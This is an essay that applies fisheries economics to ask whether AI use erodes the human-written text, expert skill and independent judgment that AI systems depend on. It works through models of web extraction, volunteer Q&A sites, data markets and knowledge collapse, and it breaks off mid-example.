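# Can AI Deployment Deplete the Human Skills and Data It Depends On?

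## The fisheries model and the human inputs to AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude learned language from books, web pages and computer code that people wrote. Specialists write and grade examples that make the systems better at law or medicine, and other people check their output for mistakes. People also use these systems to look things up, do their work and make up their minds. If that use leads people to write less in public, learn less or adopt the machine's opinion as their own, AI could deplete the human writing, expertise and independent judgment it depends on.

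Economists have studied a similar problem in fisheries since the 1950s: a fleet can shrink the fish population it depends on. Their models distinguish the stock, which is the amount of a resource that exists at one time, from renewal, which is the flow that replaces what the stock loses. With some care, the same terms apply to text, skill and judgment.

### What AI takes from people

The largest input by volume is human-written data. A language model gets most of its general knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts that model's text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest bracket on the form. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own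 crawler gathered up to May 2026, and conversations with users of its products. They also include synthetic data (training data produced by a model), some of which OpenAI generated with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists a similar mixture, plus text from physical documents that the company acquired. Neither document gives proportions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the text was written by people.

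Expert skill comes in later and in smaller quantities. Developers pay specialists to write good answers, correct bad ones and grade what a model produces. OpenAI mentions "experienced professionals" who created examples of real office work for GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour for work with no client. Mercor, one of the firms that place such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that make AI models, and roughly two thirds of the total went to the experts. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that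 demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Foody sells that knowledge, which is a reason to give his forecast less weight. Some researchers expect simulated software environments, in which a model can practise a task and learn from the result, to replace part of the human feedback. Mercor has bought a company that designs such environments.

The third input is independent judgment, meaning views that people form without taking them from the machine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes paid workers who choose between a model's answers, evaluate its safety and try to make it fail. It also describes a security product that scans software for weaknesses and suggests repairs "for human review". Older models drew on the judgment of large numbers of people. Huang and Siddarth (2023) point out in *Generative AI and the Digital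 Commons* that OpenAI used the votes of users on the discussion site Reddit to choose web pages for one early training set.

A reviewer's independence affects how many errors get through. If a model errs in 10% of cases and a reviewer working separately misses a fifth of those errors, 2% of cases go out wrong. If the reviewer instead approves whatever the model proposes, the error rate stays at 10%, and a developer who trains the next model on those approvals is training it on the old model's outputs.

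### Gordon's fishery

The economic half of the standard fishery model came from the Canadian economist Howard Scott Gordon. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, trace it to Gordon's field study on Prince Edward Island in the summer of 1951. Landings there had not risen for years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, and the fishermen were poor. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued from such cases that most of what people called overexploitation reflected the fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". Rent here means income beyond the cost of fishing, where that cost includes what the boats and crews could have earned elsewhere. Three years later the biologist Milner Schaefer added a proper model of the fish population,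 and textbooks now teach the combination as the Gordon-Schaefer model.

It starts with growth. Let $X$ be the stock, $K$ the largest stock the sea can support, and $r$ the rate at which fish multiply when they are few and food is plentiful. In a year the stock adds

$$rX\left(1-\frac{X}{K}\right).$$

This is logistic growth. With $r=0.4$ and $K=1000$ tonnes, a stock of 100 tonnes adds only 36 tonnes a year, because there are few fish to breed. A stock of 900 also adds 36, because the sea is nearly full. Growth peaks at half of $K$, where a stock of 500 tonnes adds 100 a year. That peak, $rK/4$, is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest a fleet can take every year without shrinking the stock further.

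Now add boats. If $E$ is fishing effort, which one can think of as the number of boats, and each boat catches a share $q$ of whatever stock there is, then the harvest is $qEX$ and the stock changes at the rate

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=rX\left(1-\frac{X}{K}\right)-qEX.$$

The stock settles where growth equals harvest, at $X=K(1-qE/r)$, so each extra boat shrinks the stock. With $q=0.01$, each boat catches 1% of the stock a year. Suppose a tonne of fish sells for 10 and a boat costs 20 a year to run. Three fleet sizes then stand out.

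| | Boats | Stock | Yearly catch | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 16 | 600 | 96 | 960 | 320 | 640 |
| Maximum sustainable yield | 20 | 500 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Open access | 32 | 200 | 64 | 640 | 640 | 0 |

A single owner of the whole fishery would run 16 boats and leave more fish in the water than the maximum yield requires, because fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful. Under open access, anyone may harvest and nobody pays for the effect on the stock. If a 17th boat joins, the stock eventually falls from 600 to 575 and the new boat earns a profit of 37.5 a year, so its owner gains by launching it. The other 16 boats together earn 40 less, a loss the new owner does not bear, and the fishery as a whole earns 2.5 less. Owners keep adding boats for the same reason until a boat's catch barely covers its running cost. That happens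 when $pqX=c$, where $p$ is the price and $c$ is the cost per boat, which gives a stock of $20/(10\times0.01)=200$. The fleet is then twice the size of the most profitable one and catches a third less fish.

*Bioeconomic Models*, a chapter of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization textbook *Fisheries bioeconomics* (Seijo, Defeo and Salas, 1998), derives the doubling for any parameters. In its illustration, 289 vessels would earn the most, but open access attracts 578. Cheaper fishing makes the outcome worse. If the cost of a boat in the worked example halves to 10, open access ends at a stock of 100 and a catch of 36. Li, Liu and Tu (2026) observe in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* that when costs become negligible, the fleet can grow until the stock collapses.

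The figures in the table are long-run values, and early catches can be much higher. If 32 boats arrived at an untouched stock of 1,000 tonnes, they would at first catch 320 tonnes a year, five times their eventual catch, because they would be drawing on the accumulated stock. Real fleets have followed this pattern. Perissi, Bardi and colleagues (*Dynamic patterns of overexploitation in fisheries*, 2017) fitted a simple model to several unregulated fisheries, including California's sardine fishery, where landings peaked at over 790,000 tons in 1936–37 and fell below 100 tons a year in the 1970s. The number of boats kept rising for about ten years after the catch peaked. By the same logic, the excellent performance of an AI model trained on text people wrote over several decades is weak evidence that they are still writing.

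The FAO chapter lists the model's assumptions: prices and technology stay constant, the stock responds at once to a change in effort, and the sea's capacity never changes. Few fisheries satisfy all of them, and AI satisfies them less because its technology changes from month to month. Parent and colleagues show that Gordon wavered between using the model to predict real catches and using it to think about incentives, and settled for the second. For text and skill, too, the model is best used to work out which conditions would produce depletion, since it cannot predict when depletion would happen.

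### Critical depensation

In the worked example, open access is wasteful, but the fish survive because fishing becomes unprofitable as the stock shrinks, and boats stop coming. If the government then bans fishing, the stock of 200 tonnes grows by 64 tonnes in the first year and continues to recover. According to the FAO chapter, this result holds only if the stock at which fishing becomes unprofitable is above the minimum viable population.

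Logistic growth has no such minimum. In some species, though, each fish does worse when there are few others. *Ten principles from evolutionary ecology essential for effective marine conservation* gives the example of abalone and sea urchins, which barely move and which fertilise few eggs when their neighbours are far away. Schooling fish that defend themselves in numbers become easier prey as the school shrinks. Biologists call this depensation, or an Allee effect. It is critical depensation when the effect is so strong that a stock below a certain level keeps shrinking even if harvesting stops. Li and colleagues write it by adding a factor to the growth term:

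$$rX\left(1-\frac{X}{K}\right)\left(\frac{X}{A}-1\right).$$

Below the threshold $A$, the last bracket is negative, so growth is too. If $A=250$ in the example, boats still make a profit when the stock falls to 250 tonnes, so under open access they keep fishing until it nears 200, where fishing stops being profitable. Even with no fishing, a stock of 200 tonnes loses about 13 tonnes a year, and it keeps shrinking until the fish are gone. A fishing ban would therefore save the stock at 260 tonnes but not at 240. This is one reason fishery managers use harvest control rules, which set in advance how the permitted catch falls as the measured stock falls.

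In a milder version, the fish survive but recover slowly. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2026) models stocks that start breeding poorly when they fall to one level and breed well again only when they reach a higher one, so returning to the first level is not enough to restore good breeding.

The cod off Newfoundland are the standard case. *Collapse and recovery times in non-linear harvesting with demographic stochasticity* (2019) recounts how Canada stopped commercial fishing for northern cod in July 1992 and how the population then failed to rebound, which led researchers to models with depensation. To adds that the stock rose modestly between 2005 and 2016 and has since levelled off. The most direct evidence comes from a neighbouring population on the south coast. *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod* (Perälä, Hutchings and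 Kuparinen, 2022) compared the number of young fish with the mass of spawning adults for each year from 1959 to 2017 and fitted four growth curves, two of which allowed depensation. Those two fit the data clearly better. They placed the threshold at roughly 86,000 to 90,000 tonnes, about 45% of the largest spawning stock on record, though different limits on the parameters lowered it to between 62,000 and 65,000 tonnes. Below this threshold recovery is impaired, but the stock will not necessarily die out.

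In the cod study, all four curves fitted the data about equally well until the mid-1970s. They became distinguishable only once the stock was small. Looking for a tipping point in public writing or in the supply of surgeons is similarly hard, because records from years when these were plentiful would fit either a threshold or no threshold.

### The objection that copying removes nothing

Li and colleagues define a common-pool resource by two properties: it is hard to keep people out, and what one user takes is no longer there for others. Public text has the first property but not the second, because a crawler that copies a web page leaves it in place for other crawlers to copy, whereas a boat that catches a fish leaves one fewer for other boats.

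Writers on AI and the "digital commons" have often overlooked this. Huang and Siddarth define common-pool resources as rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for the next, but a page later they describe digital goods as non-rivalrous. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) compares AI developers with the few who "exhaust a common pool of resources" for their own gain. The comparison fails if taken literally, because training on a Wikipedia article doesn't use it up.

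What AI could do is change the behaviour of the people who would have written the next article. Huang and Siddarth describe one route, which earlier researchers named the paradox of reuse: a tool passes on what a website contains, people stop visiting the site, and the site loses the visitors among whom it used to find its contributors. Nobody has removed anything, and yet less arrives. Or AI use could make the existing stock lose its value sooner. Either way the fishery equation has to change. Let $a$ be the amount of AI use, and write

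$$\frac{dX}{dt}=n(a)\,X\left(1-\frac{X}{K}\right)-\lambda(a)\,X.$$

Decay at the rate $\lambda$ replaces the harvest $qEX$. This decay would go on without any AI, because text goes out of date and experts retire. AI use may change the two coefficients by lowering the renewal rate $n$, raising the decay rate $\lambda$, or both. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) uses an equation of this form for the part of the web that crawlers can reach. Its extraction rate, $a$, is the share of a page's value that an AI search engine keeps without sending a visit back. Extraction in that model "does not remove content directly".

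Lower renewal and faster decay can deplete a stock as severely as harvesting. In an invented example with $K=1000$, renewal at 0.4 and decay at 0.1, the stock settles at $K(1-\lambda/n)=750$. If AI use lowers renewal to 0.25 and raises decay to 0.15, the stock settles at 400, a loss of nearly half without any harvesting. In a fisheries parallel, Kuparinen and Hutchings (2014) found in *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* that a rise in natural deaths among adult cod, perhaps because seals ate more of them, was enough to turn normal recovery into depensation, with no extra fishing.

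So the objection is right that copying text does not remove it from the web. The equation still holds, but the remedy is different from a fishery's, where a shrinking stock calls for catching less. Limiting copying would achieve nothing by itself if readers still got their answers from a chatbot instead of visiting the website. A company could also copy everything without doing harm if enough readers or money went back to the writers.

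Scarcity also limits fishing in a way that may not apply to AI. Boats leave when fish become scarce, because the remaining fish are expensive to catch. A developer that holds a copy of last year's web pays nothing extra when people add less to the web this year, and its customers may not notice until the answers are out of date. However, unlike a caught fish, which can no longer breed, a text from 2015 stays available for training as long as somebody keeps the file.

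### What would have to be true of each input

The comparison holds only if a resource wears out and needs replacing, and AI use slows the replacement or speeds up the wear. The people who decide to use AI must also avoid most of the resulting loss, as the owner of the 17th boat does. Text, skill and judgment meet these conditions to different degrees.

Some text loses its value faster than other text. Euclid is as useful as ever, while a guide to last year's software is nearly worthless. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still crawling the web in mid-2026, which suggests that new pages are worth having. The comparison with a fishery also requires that people who get answers from AI write less in public, or that website owners block crawlers. A rise in the total number of words would not refute this, because AI can produce words easily and only text that adds something the models do not already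 contain counts. Synthetic data must also be an imperfect replacement for human writing. Repeated training on model output can make a model less accurate and its output less varied, which researchers call model collapse. If developers can avoid that, a decline in human writing might hurt readers much more than it hurts AI companies. A tipping point would also require a group of writers that loses members faster as it shrinks. A question-and-answer site could behave like the abalone, because fewer people would ask questions if there were fewer people to answer them.

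A lawyer who spends an hour grading a model's answers loses time she could have spent on a client, but she keeps her skill and might even improve it. A profession loses skill when experienced people retire and renews it through years of supervised work by beginners. The fisheries model therefore fits expert skill only if AI takes over the tasks from which beginners learn, so that they never acquire the skill, or if experienced people lose an ability because a tool now does the work for them, which is called deskilling. A firm that gives its junior work to a model saves the wages now, but the whole profession could be short of senior people fifteen years later.

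Experts have to be paid for their labour, and this counteracts depletion by giving people a reason to become experts. But a rate of $400 an hour is a stronger reason for existing lawyers to take the work than for students to enter law. A student choosing a degree has to guess whether the demand will last, and the fee for grading an answer does not go to the people who train beginners. Skill is also the input with the most obvious route to critical depensation, since it takes experts to train experts.

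Judgment fits the fisheries model least well, because in one sense there is no stock of it. Each case calls for a new judgment, and a hospital that worries about its doctors copying the machine can ask them to write down a diagnosis before they see the machine's. If that restores their independence, the hospital had a bad procedure rather than a depleted stock. The fishery comparison applies only if the loss persists after the procedure is fixed. That could happen if people became worse at doing the task without the tool because they had too little practice; judgment would then be a kind of skill, with the same slow renewal. It could also happen if reviewers who never see the AI's answer had learned what they know from the same few AI models, and so made the same mistakes.

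Economists use the term effort elasticity for how sharply people cut their own learning effort when AI advice becomes more accurate. Better advice adds to what people know if this response is weak, but reduces it if the response is strong. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of a formal model in which shared knowledge collapses, argues that the model's result depends mainly on this elasticity and objects that nobody has measured it.

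## Models of the open web as a harvested resource

Of the three inputs, public writing has the model closest to Gordon's fishery. In *When Search Eats the Web*, Peyronnet treats crawlable pages as the stock and AI search companies as the fleet. For decades, publishers let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them visitors, from whom they earned money. AI search engines copy the same pages but send fewer visitors. In *Answering Without Referring*, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that wider access to AI search cut search use by 9.4% and that informational sites lost the most referrals.

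Peyronnet writes the extraction rate as $e$, which is 0 for a plain list of links and 1 for an engine that answers everything itself and sends no users to other sites.

### How publishers respond to extraction

A publisher can leave its site open to crawlers or block them. An open site earns $r(1-e)\theta$, where $\theta$ is the quality of its content on a scale from 0 to 1, $r$ is the revenue from search traffic per unit of quality before the engine takes its share, and $e$ is that share. A site that blocks crawlers earns $\omega\theta-\kappa$, where $\omega\theta$ is income from subscriptions, licensing and a direct audience, and $\kappa$ is a fixed cost of blocking.

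Peyronnet's numerical example has $r=1$, $\omega=0.6$ and $\kappa=0.3$, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best publisher earns 0.3 by blocking crawlers, so it blocks them once $e$ passes 0.70. A publisher of quality 0.5 would earn nothing by blocking, so it stays open even if the engine keeps everything. The best publishers therefore block first, which lowers the average quality of the content crawlers can still reach.

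Publishers that stay open have less money for new content. They also have a reason to make their content more perishable, because an engine can replace a lasting explanation with an answer more easily than it can replace live data or an interactive tool. Peyronnet assumes that the decay rate rises in a straight line, $\lambda(e)=0.05+0.1e$ in the example. The three reactions enter the earlier equation for renewal and decay, $dX/dt=n(e)X(1-X/K)-\lambda(e)X$, where $X$ is now the volume of usable content and $K$ the most the web can hold. The renewal rate is

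$$n(e)=\pi r(1-e)\,\mu(e).$$

Here $\mu(e)$ is the combined quality of the publishers still open, and $\pi$ is the amount of new content that a unit of revenue produces, 1.2 in the example. As before, the volume settles at $K(1-\lambda/n)$ as long as renewal exceeds decay. Peyronnet proves that if the web could sustain itself without extraction, renewal equals decay at exactly one extraction rate. At or above that rate, the crawlable web shrinks towards zero.

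In the example, this threshold is about 0.738. Without extraction, renewal is 0.6, decay is 0.05, and the web fills 92% of its capacity. At $e=0.70$, renewal has dropped to 0.18 and decay has risen to 0.12, so the web fills only a third of its capacity. Publishers start blocking crawlers at this point, and the remaining third disappears when extraction reaches the threshold, less than 0.04 higher. Only the best 11% of publishers have blocked crawlers by then, so a low count of blocked sites would be weak evidence that the web is safe. The threshold would be 0.786 if no publisher could block, and 0.829 if publishers could block but content did not become more perishable.

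The outcome Peyronnet calls extinction would be slow and reversible. If the unit of time is a year, an extraction rate of 0.8 eventually shrinks the crawlable web by about 6% a year. The model has no critical depensation, meaning that there is no stock size below which the web can't recover. Its threshold is a rate of extraction, so even a very small crawlable web would grow back if the companies cut their rate below that threshold.

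### Competition, short-sightedness and user satisfaction

Peyronnet measures a company's gain by multiplying its extraction rate by the quality and volume of the crawlable web. A single company maximizing its long-run average gain chooses a rate of about 0.537, which leaves 63% of capacity. When several such companies share the readers equally, publishers respond to the average rate, and each company extracts more than a single company would.

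| Companies | Extraction rate | Surviving volume (share of capacity) | Combined gain (one company = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.537 | 0.63 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.52 | 95 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.36 | 74 |
| 6 to 17 | 0.700 | 0.33 | 69 |
| 50 | 0.724 | 0.14 | 28 |

If two companies each extract at a rate of 0.537 and one raises its rate to 0.637, the crawlable web loses about 10% of its long-run value. The company that raised its rate still gains 6% because it keeps more of each page, but its rival loses 10%, and together they lose 2%. The owner of the 17th boat in Gordon's fishery faced the same choice. As the number of companies grows, the extraction rate approaches the threshold and their combined gain approaches zero, although the web survives with any finite number of companies.

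This result needs the extra assumption that each further step in extraction does at least as much damage as the previous one. The example satisfies this assumption, but other parameters might not. With four or more companies, the example also has a worse equilibrium in which all of them extract everything and no single company can revive the web by holding back.

A short-sighted company maximises the value of today's answers and takes the current web as given. Until publishers start to block, it expects to lose nothing by extracting more, so it raises its extraction rate to at least 0.70. With Peyronnet's parameters, a single short-sighted company stops at 0.70, just below the threshold, because a higher rate would lead its best sources to block it. With three or more such companies, the rate rises to 1, since each bears only part of the loss in quality that it causes. A single company would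 cross the threshold if publishers ran out of money before any of them found it worthwhile to block. For instance, if a unit of revenue produced 0.7 units of content instead of 1.2, the threshold would drop to 0.667, below the company's rate of 0.70.

The company would not learn from user satisfaction tests that it was extracting too much. Peyronnet assumes that, for any given state of the web, users prefer direct answers to links. A company that tests fuller answers on half its users compares the two groups on the same day's web, so the group with fuller answers is always more satisfied, even beyond the threshold. Satisfaction would decline over the years as the web shrank, but each new test would still favour more extraction. In the long run, users would be better off with a lower extraction rate than any company would choose. If they value a visit half as much as a direct answer, their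 best rate in the example is about 0.35.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Peyronnet chose the parameters so that blocking would begin before extinction, rather than estimating them from data. The figure of 0.738 is therefore not a forecast, and nobody yet knows which side of the threshold the real web is on.

The assumption about funding is the weakest part of the model. Peyronnet leaves donations, newsletters and direct visits out of the decision to block, which is reasonable because a publisher receives them either way. But the renewal equation also omits them, even though they would still pay for new writing. This is why renewal falls to exactly zero when $e$ reaches 1. These other sources may shrink too, though not necessarily to zero. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that Wikimedia's donations and news organisations' subscriptions also depend on people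 visiting.

The model also leaves out volunteers, who write without being paid. If they add a constant 0.2 to the renewal rate, a quarter of all renewal before any extraction, the crawlable web never goes extinct. The level at which it settles still falls steeply, from 94% of capacity to 25% when the engines keep everything. Any addition above 0.15, the highest decay rate in the example, prevents extinction.

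Peyronnet's model also leaves out text written by AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred most central sites and 27.5% on the least central ones. These pages cost little to produce, so they can multiply without income from visits. The model underestimates renewal if they contain something new, but if they mostly repeat what is already online, the number of pages could rise while the volume of usable content falls.

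The extinction of the crawlable web would also not mean that people had stopped writing. When $e=1$ in the example, half of all publishers have blocked crawlers, but their pages still exist, readers can still pay for them, and an AI company could license them.

Peyronnet has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper lists an affiliation with IBOU, a search engine company that promises in its *Manifesto* to reward people who publish online, particularly by sending them visitors. Anyone can check the proofs, but this interest is a reason to look hard at the assumption that visits pay for everything. Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, reaches a similar conclusion with a separate model, in which a platform that gives too little weight to future content sends too few readers back to sustain costly writing. Chan adds that visits also help search engines identify good sources,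 so fewer visits make ordinary search worse and push more people to AI, which reduces visits further.

### Volunteers who take on harder questions

Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, starts from volunteers and comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. The model describes a site like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions without pay. A contributor who sees a question can answer it or leave it for someone else. Once anybody answers, every contributor gets a benefit $\alpha V$ from the answer being available. The person who writes it also gets a personal reward $u$, such as reputation, and bears a cost $C+c_i$, where $C$ is the general difficulty of the question and $c_i$ varies between contributors. People answer when their $c_i$ is below a cutoff $\hat c$, at which answering is worth exactly as much as waiting:

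$$\alpha V+u-(C+\hat c)=\frac{\delta F}{1-(1-F)\delta}\,\alpha V.$$

The right-hand side is the value of waiting. It depends on $F$, the chance that the next person to see the question will answer it, and on $\delta$, which discounts for delay.

When an AI trained on the site's answers takes the easy questions, the next person is less likely to be able to handle one that remains. $F$ therefore falls and waiting is worth less, so contributors answer questions they would previously have left to others. Suppose the individual costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with $\alpha V=1$, $C=1$, $u=0.8$ and $\delta=0.9$. Without AI, people answer when their cost is below 0.18. If the AI handles everything up to a cost of 0.10, people answer up to a cost of 0.24. More questions get answers, and Gans concludes that the training data expand.

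However, the human part of the data gets smaller. In this example, people used to cover the range from 0 to 0.18 and now cover only 0.10 to 0.24, so the chance that a given contributor answers falls from 18% to 14%. This holds in general, because a higher cutoff lowers the left-hand side of the equation, so the chance that somebody else answers must also fall. People write fewer answers, but to harder questions. That could be a good trade for training, since a model gains little from another answer to a question it can already handle.

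In Gans's model, answers never go out of date, so the AI never loses its ability to answer easy questions. In practice, a new version of a programming language makes some old answers wrong. Users who couldn't get a good answer from the AI would then return to the site and post even easy questions. This would renew the stock of answers, but only if the site and its contributors were still there. Gans acknowledges that a site relying on advertising may lose so much traffic that it cannot cover its fixed costs, and that AI companies might then have to fund it. The volunteers in Gans's model can therefore depend on site visits, as Peyronnet's publishers do.

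The other weak point is the reward $u$, which Gans holds fixed. It could fall if there are fewer users to award reputation points, or if contributors dislike giving free material to AI companies. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024) notes that there was little research on how contributors react to such commercial use. Payment could replace some of the lost reward, but Gans finds that it works less well than one might expect, because higher pay makes everyone more likely to answer, which gives each contributor more reason to wait for somebody else.

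### What happens when AI companies pay

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that creators would put in too little effort even if copyright law required AI companies to pay for what they train on. In the paper's model, each creator's work is an imperfect estimate of the best answer to a question, and more effort makes the estimate more precise. If companies take the work for free, effort drops to zero because the model assumes that creators have no other reward, such as readers or reputation. This result therefore has little bearing on Gans's volunteers.

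Even when an AI company pays for original work, it can buy too little of it. Suppose a creator's work overlaps with nobody else's, each unit of effort is worth 1 to the company, and $h$ units cost the creator $h^2/2$. At a price $p$ per unit, the creator supplies $h=p$ units. Their combined gain, $h-h^2/2$, is largest at $h=1$. But the company pays $ph=h^2$, so its own gain is $h-h^2$, and it buys only half a unit. It doesn't buy more because it would have to pay a higher price for every unit.

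Creators who imitate each other lose less than original creators. Their work is so repetitive that the ideal amount of effort is already small, and the company gains little by cutting it. In a large market of only imitators, effort is about 79% of the ideal. Dai and colleagues call the greater loss for original creators an "originality penalty", although the company need not pay them a lower price. In a January draft of the same paper, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) attributed the overall shortfall partly to the similarity of creators' work. The July version attributes it to the company's power as a buyer and finds that similarity only affects who bears it.

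The July version also proves a long-run result that the January draft had only conjectured. Original and imitative data form two stocks, and both decay. As the AI improves, imitators rely on it more and repeat its errors, so each additional piece of imitative data adds less. The company pays everyone the same price, and most of any increase would go to imitators. Once their data add almost nothing, the price cannot exceed $1/(1+R)$ of the most that a unit of original data can add, where $R$ is the number of imitators per original creator at that price. With nine imitators per original creator, the limit is a tenth of that maximum.

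If original creators earn too little and leave, the AI's precision has a ceiling that no amount of imitative data can raise. Imitators share other errors that would create a ceiling even if they ignored the AI, but their reliance on it lowers that ceiling. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision" because a better model weakens its own future supply of data. The ceiling result assumes that every original creator leaves, but whether they all would depends on what else they could earn.

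The model's result also depends heavily on the assumption that the company pays a single price to all types of creator. Dai and colleagues concede in a footnote that a company able to pay by type could keep its original creators. They defend the assumption by arguing that buyers of bulk web text cannot easily check who is original. This is plausible for a licence that covers a million pages, but much less so for the lawyers and other specialists whom AI developers already recruit individually.

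### A shared archive that people and AI both write

*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) includes the AI text that Peyronnet leaves out. It simulates an archive, such as Wikipedia or a collection of computer code, to which people and AI both contribute. The archive's size and quality, the AI's skill, people's skill, and the number of questions people ask the AI all change together. Editors or reviewers admit more AI text when it is accurate. People learn from both the archive and the AI, and they ask the AI more when they know less.

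The same equations produce growth or collapse, depending on the coefficients. When the coefficient for human contributions is ten times the one for AI contributions, the archive and human skill both grow larger than they would without AI, though quality is slightly lower. When the ratio is reversed, the archive's quality and the AI's skill fall. If people also learn more from the AI than from the archive, human skill declines too. People then ask more questions, which adds more poor text to the archive and lowers everyone's skill further.

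Nettasinghe and Zhao conclude that a stricter gate can stop this collapse. But in the strict-gate scenario they also raised the human coefficient from 0.05 to 0.25 and cut the AI coefficient from 0.5 to 0.3. Either change would have helped by itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect. In another scenario they greatly increased how much the AI learns from human feedback. The AI's skill kept rising while the archive's quality drifted down and human skill levelled off. If that is realistic, AI companies could do well while the archive got worse, and would have little commercial reason to repair it.

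Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted the equation for the archive's size to English Wikipedia, for the 33 months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the 33 months after. The coefficient on active editors fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the AI coefficient rose from about zero to 0.96. They had no data on how many questions people asked an AI, so they used Wikipedia's own page views as a substitute, and they didn't measure which pages AI had written. The 0.96 therefore describes how the number of new pages moved with readership after 2022, and is not strong evidence that AI has replaced human writers on Wikipedia. They call the fit a proof of concept and not a causal test.

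## Models of shared knowledge that shrinks when people stop learning

Unlike the models of the open web, which track what people publish, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) tracks what people know. It models how a community's shared knowledge changes when an AI gives each person good advice about their own case. In the model, better advice can lead to worse decisions in the long run, and under some conditions the shared knowledge disappears altogether.

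### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

A decision in the model requires general knowledge, which is the same for everyone, and specific knowledge about the particular case. For example, a doctor has to understand the disease and know the patient's symptoms. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, because she can learn nothing from the symptoms without understanding the disease, and she learns more from them the better she understands it.

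Formally, each person estimates two unknown numbers, one general and one specific, and an estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. The stock of shared knowledge, $X$, is the precision of the general estimate, meaning one divided by the variance of its error. At $X=4$ the typical error is half a unit and people get the general part right 95% of the time. At $X=1$ they get it right 68% of the time. Write $G(X)$ for this chance, and $G(Y)$ for the chance of getting the specific part right when its precision is $Y$. If a decision pays off only when both parts are right, a person who puts in effort $h$ can expect

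$$G(X)\,G(Y)-\frac{h^{\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

The last term is the cost of effort, and $\alpha$, which is above 1, sets how steeply it rises.

Effort makes $Y$ larger, which is the only reason anyone learns. As a by-product, it adds a little to the general knowledge that the next cohort inherits. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT research centre that issued the paper, gives the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. She benefits from fixing her own system, while a public write-up of the solution mostly helps strangers. Each person is one of very many, so nobody takes the benefit to others into account.

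AI advice also increases $Y$, without requiring any effort. It replaces the private benefit that made people learn, so they learn less and the by-product shrinks too.

### How shared knowledge goes out of date

General knowledge needs renewal because the world changes: new diseases appear and new treatments replace old ones. If $E$ is the new public learning in one period and $S$ measures how much the world changes before the next, the stock becomes $X'$, where

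$$\frac{1}{X'}=\frac{1}{X+E}+S.$$

The stock of knowledge becomes more precise as people learn and less precise as conditions change. With $S=0.1$, a community needs $E$ of about 2.67 each period to hold its stock at 4. If it contributes only 1, the stock falls to 3.33 in the next period and eventually settles at 2.70. The stock can never exceed $1/S=10$, because even perfect knowledge would be slightly out of date a period later. In the earlier equation for renewal and decay, AI lowers renewal but does not change decay.

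A small stock of knowledge takes very little learning to maintain. The amount required is $SX^2/(1-SX)$, so a stock of 0.4 needs only 0.017. For the same reason, collapse is slow. If everybody stopped learning, a stock of 4 would fall to 0.8 after ten periods and would still be about 0.1 after a hundred. The model does not specify how long a period is, so it cannot be used to predict when a collapse would happen.

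### When learning collapses

As the stock shrinks, the community needs less learning to maintain it, but people also have less reason to learn. Whether the stock can fall to zero depends on which effect is stronger. Near zero, halving the stock cuts the required learning by 75%. It also cuts both the chance of getting the general part right and the reward for effort by about 29%.

The reward elasticity is the percentage change in effort for each 1% change in its reward, which in this model equals $1/(\alpha-1)$. If it is exactly 4, a 29% cut in the reward reduces effort to a quarter, which just matches the lower requirement. If it is above 4, effort falls faster than the requirement and a small enough stock shrinks to zero, whereas below 4 even a tiny stock grows back. The trap therefore exists only if $\alpha$ is below 1.25.

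An elasticity of 4 means a very strong response. If the reward for an extra hour of study halved, someone studying ten hours a week would cut back to less than 40 minutes. The burden of an extra hour would also have to rise so slowly that doubling a person's study time increased it by only 19%.

The other condition for complete collapse is that AI accuracy exceeds a threshold. Take an invented example with a reward elasticity of 5 and $S=0.1$. Let $a$ be the precision that AI advice adds to the specific estimate, which has a precision of 1 without it. Assume that the community is large and each person's own effort is small, so public learning is

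$$E=30\left[G(X)\,\frac{\exp(-a/2)}{\sqrt{1+a}}\right]^5.$$

The fraction shows how AI advice reduces the reward for effort. Starting from a large stock, the community ends up as follows.

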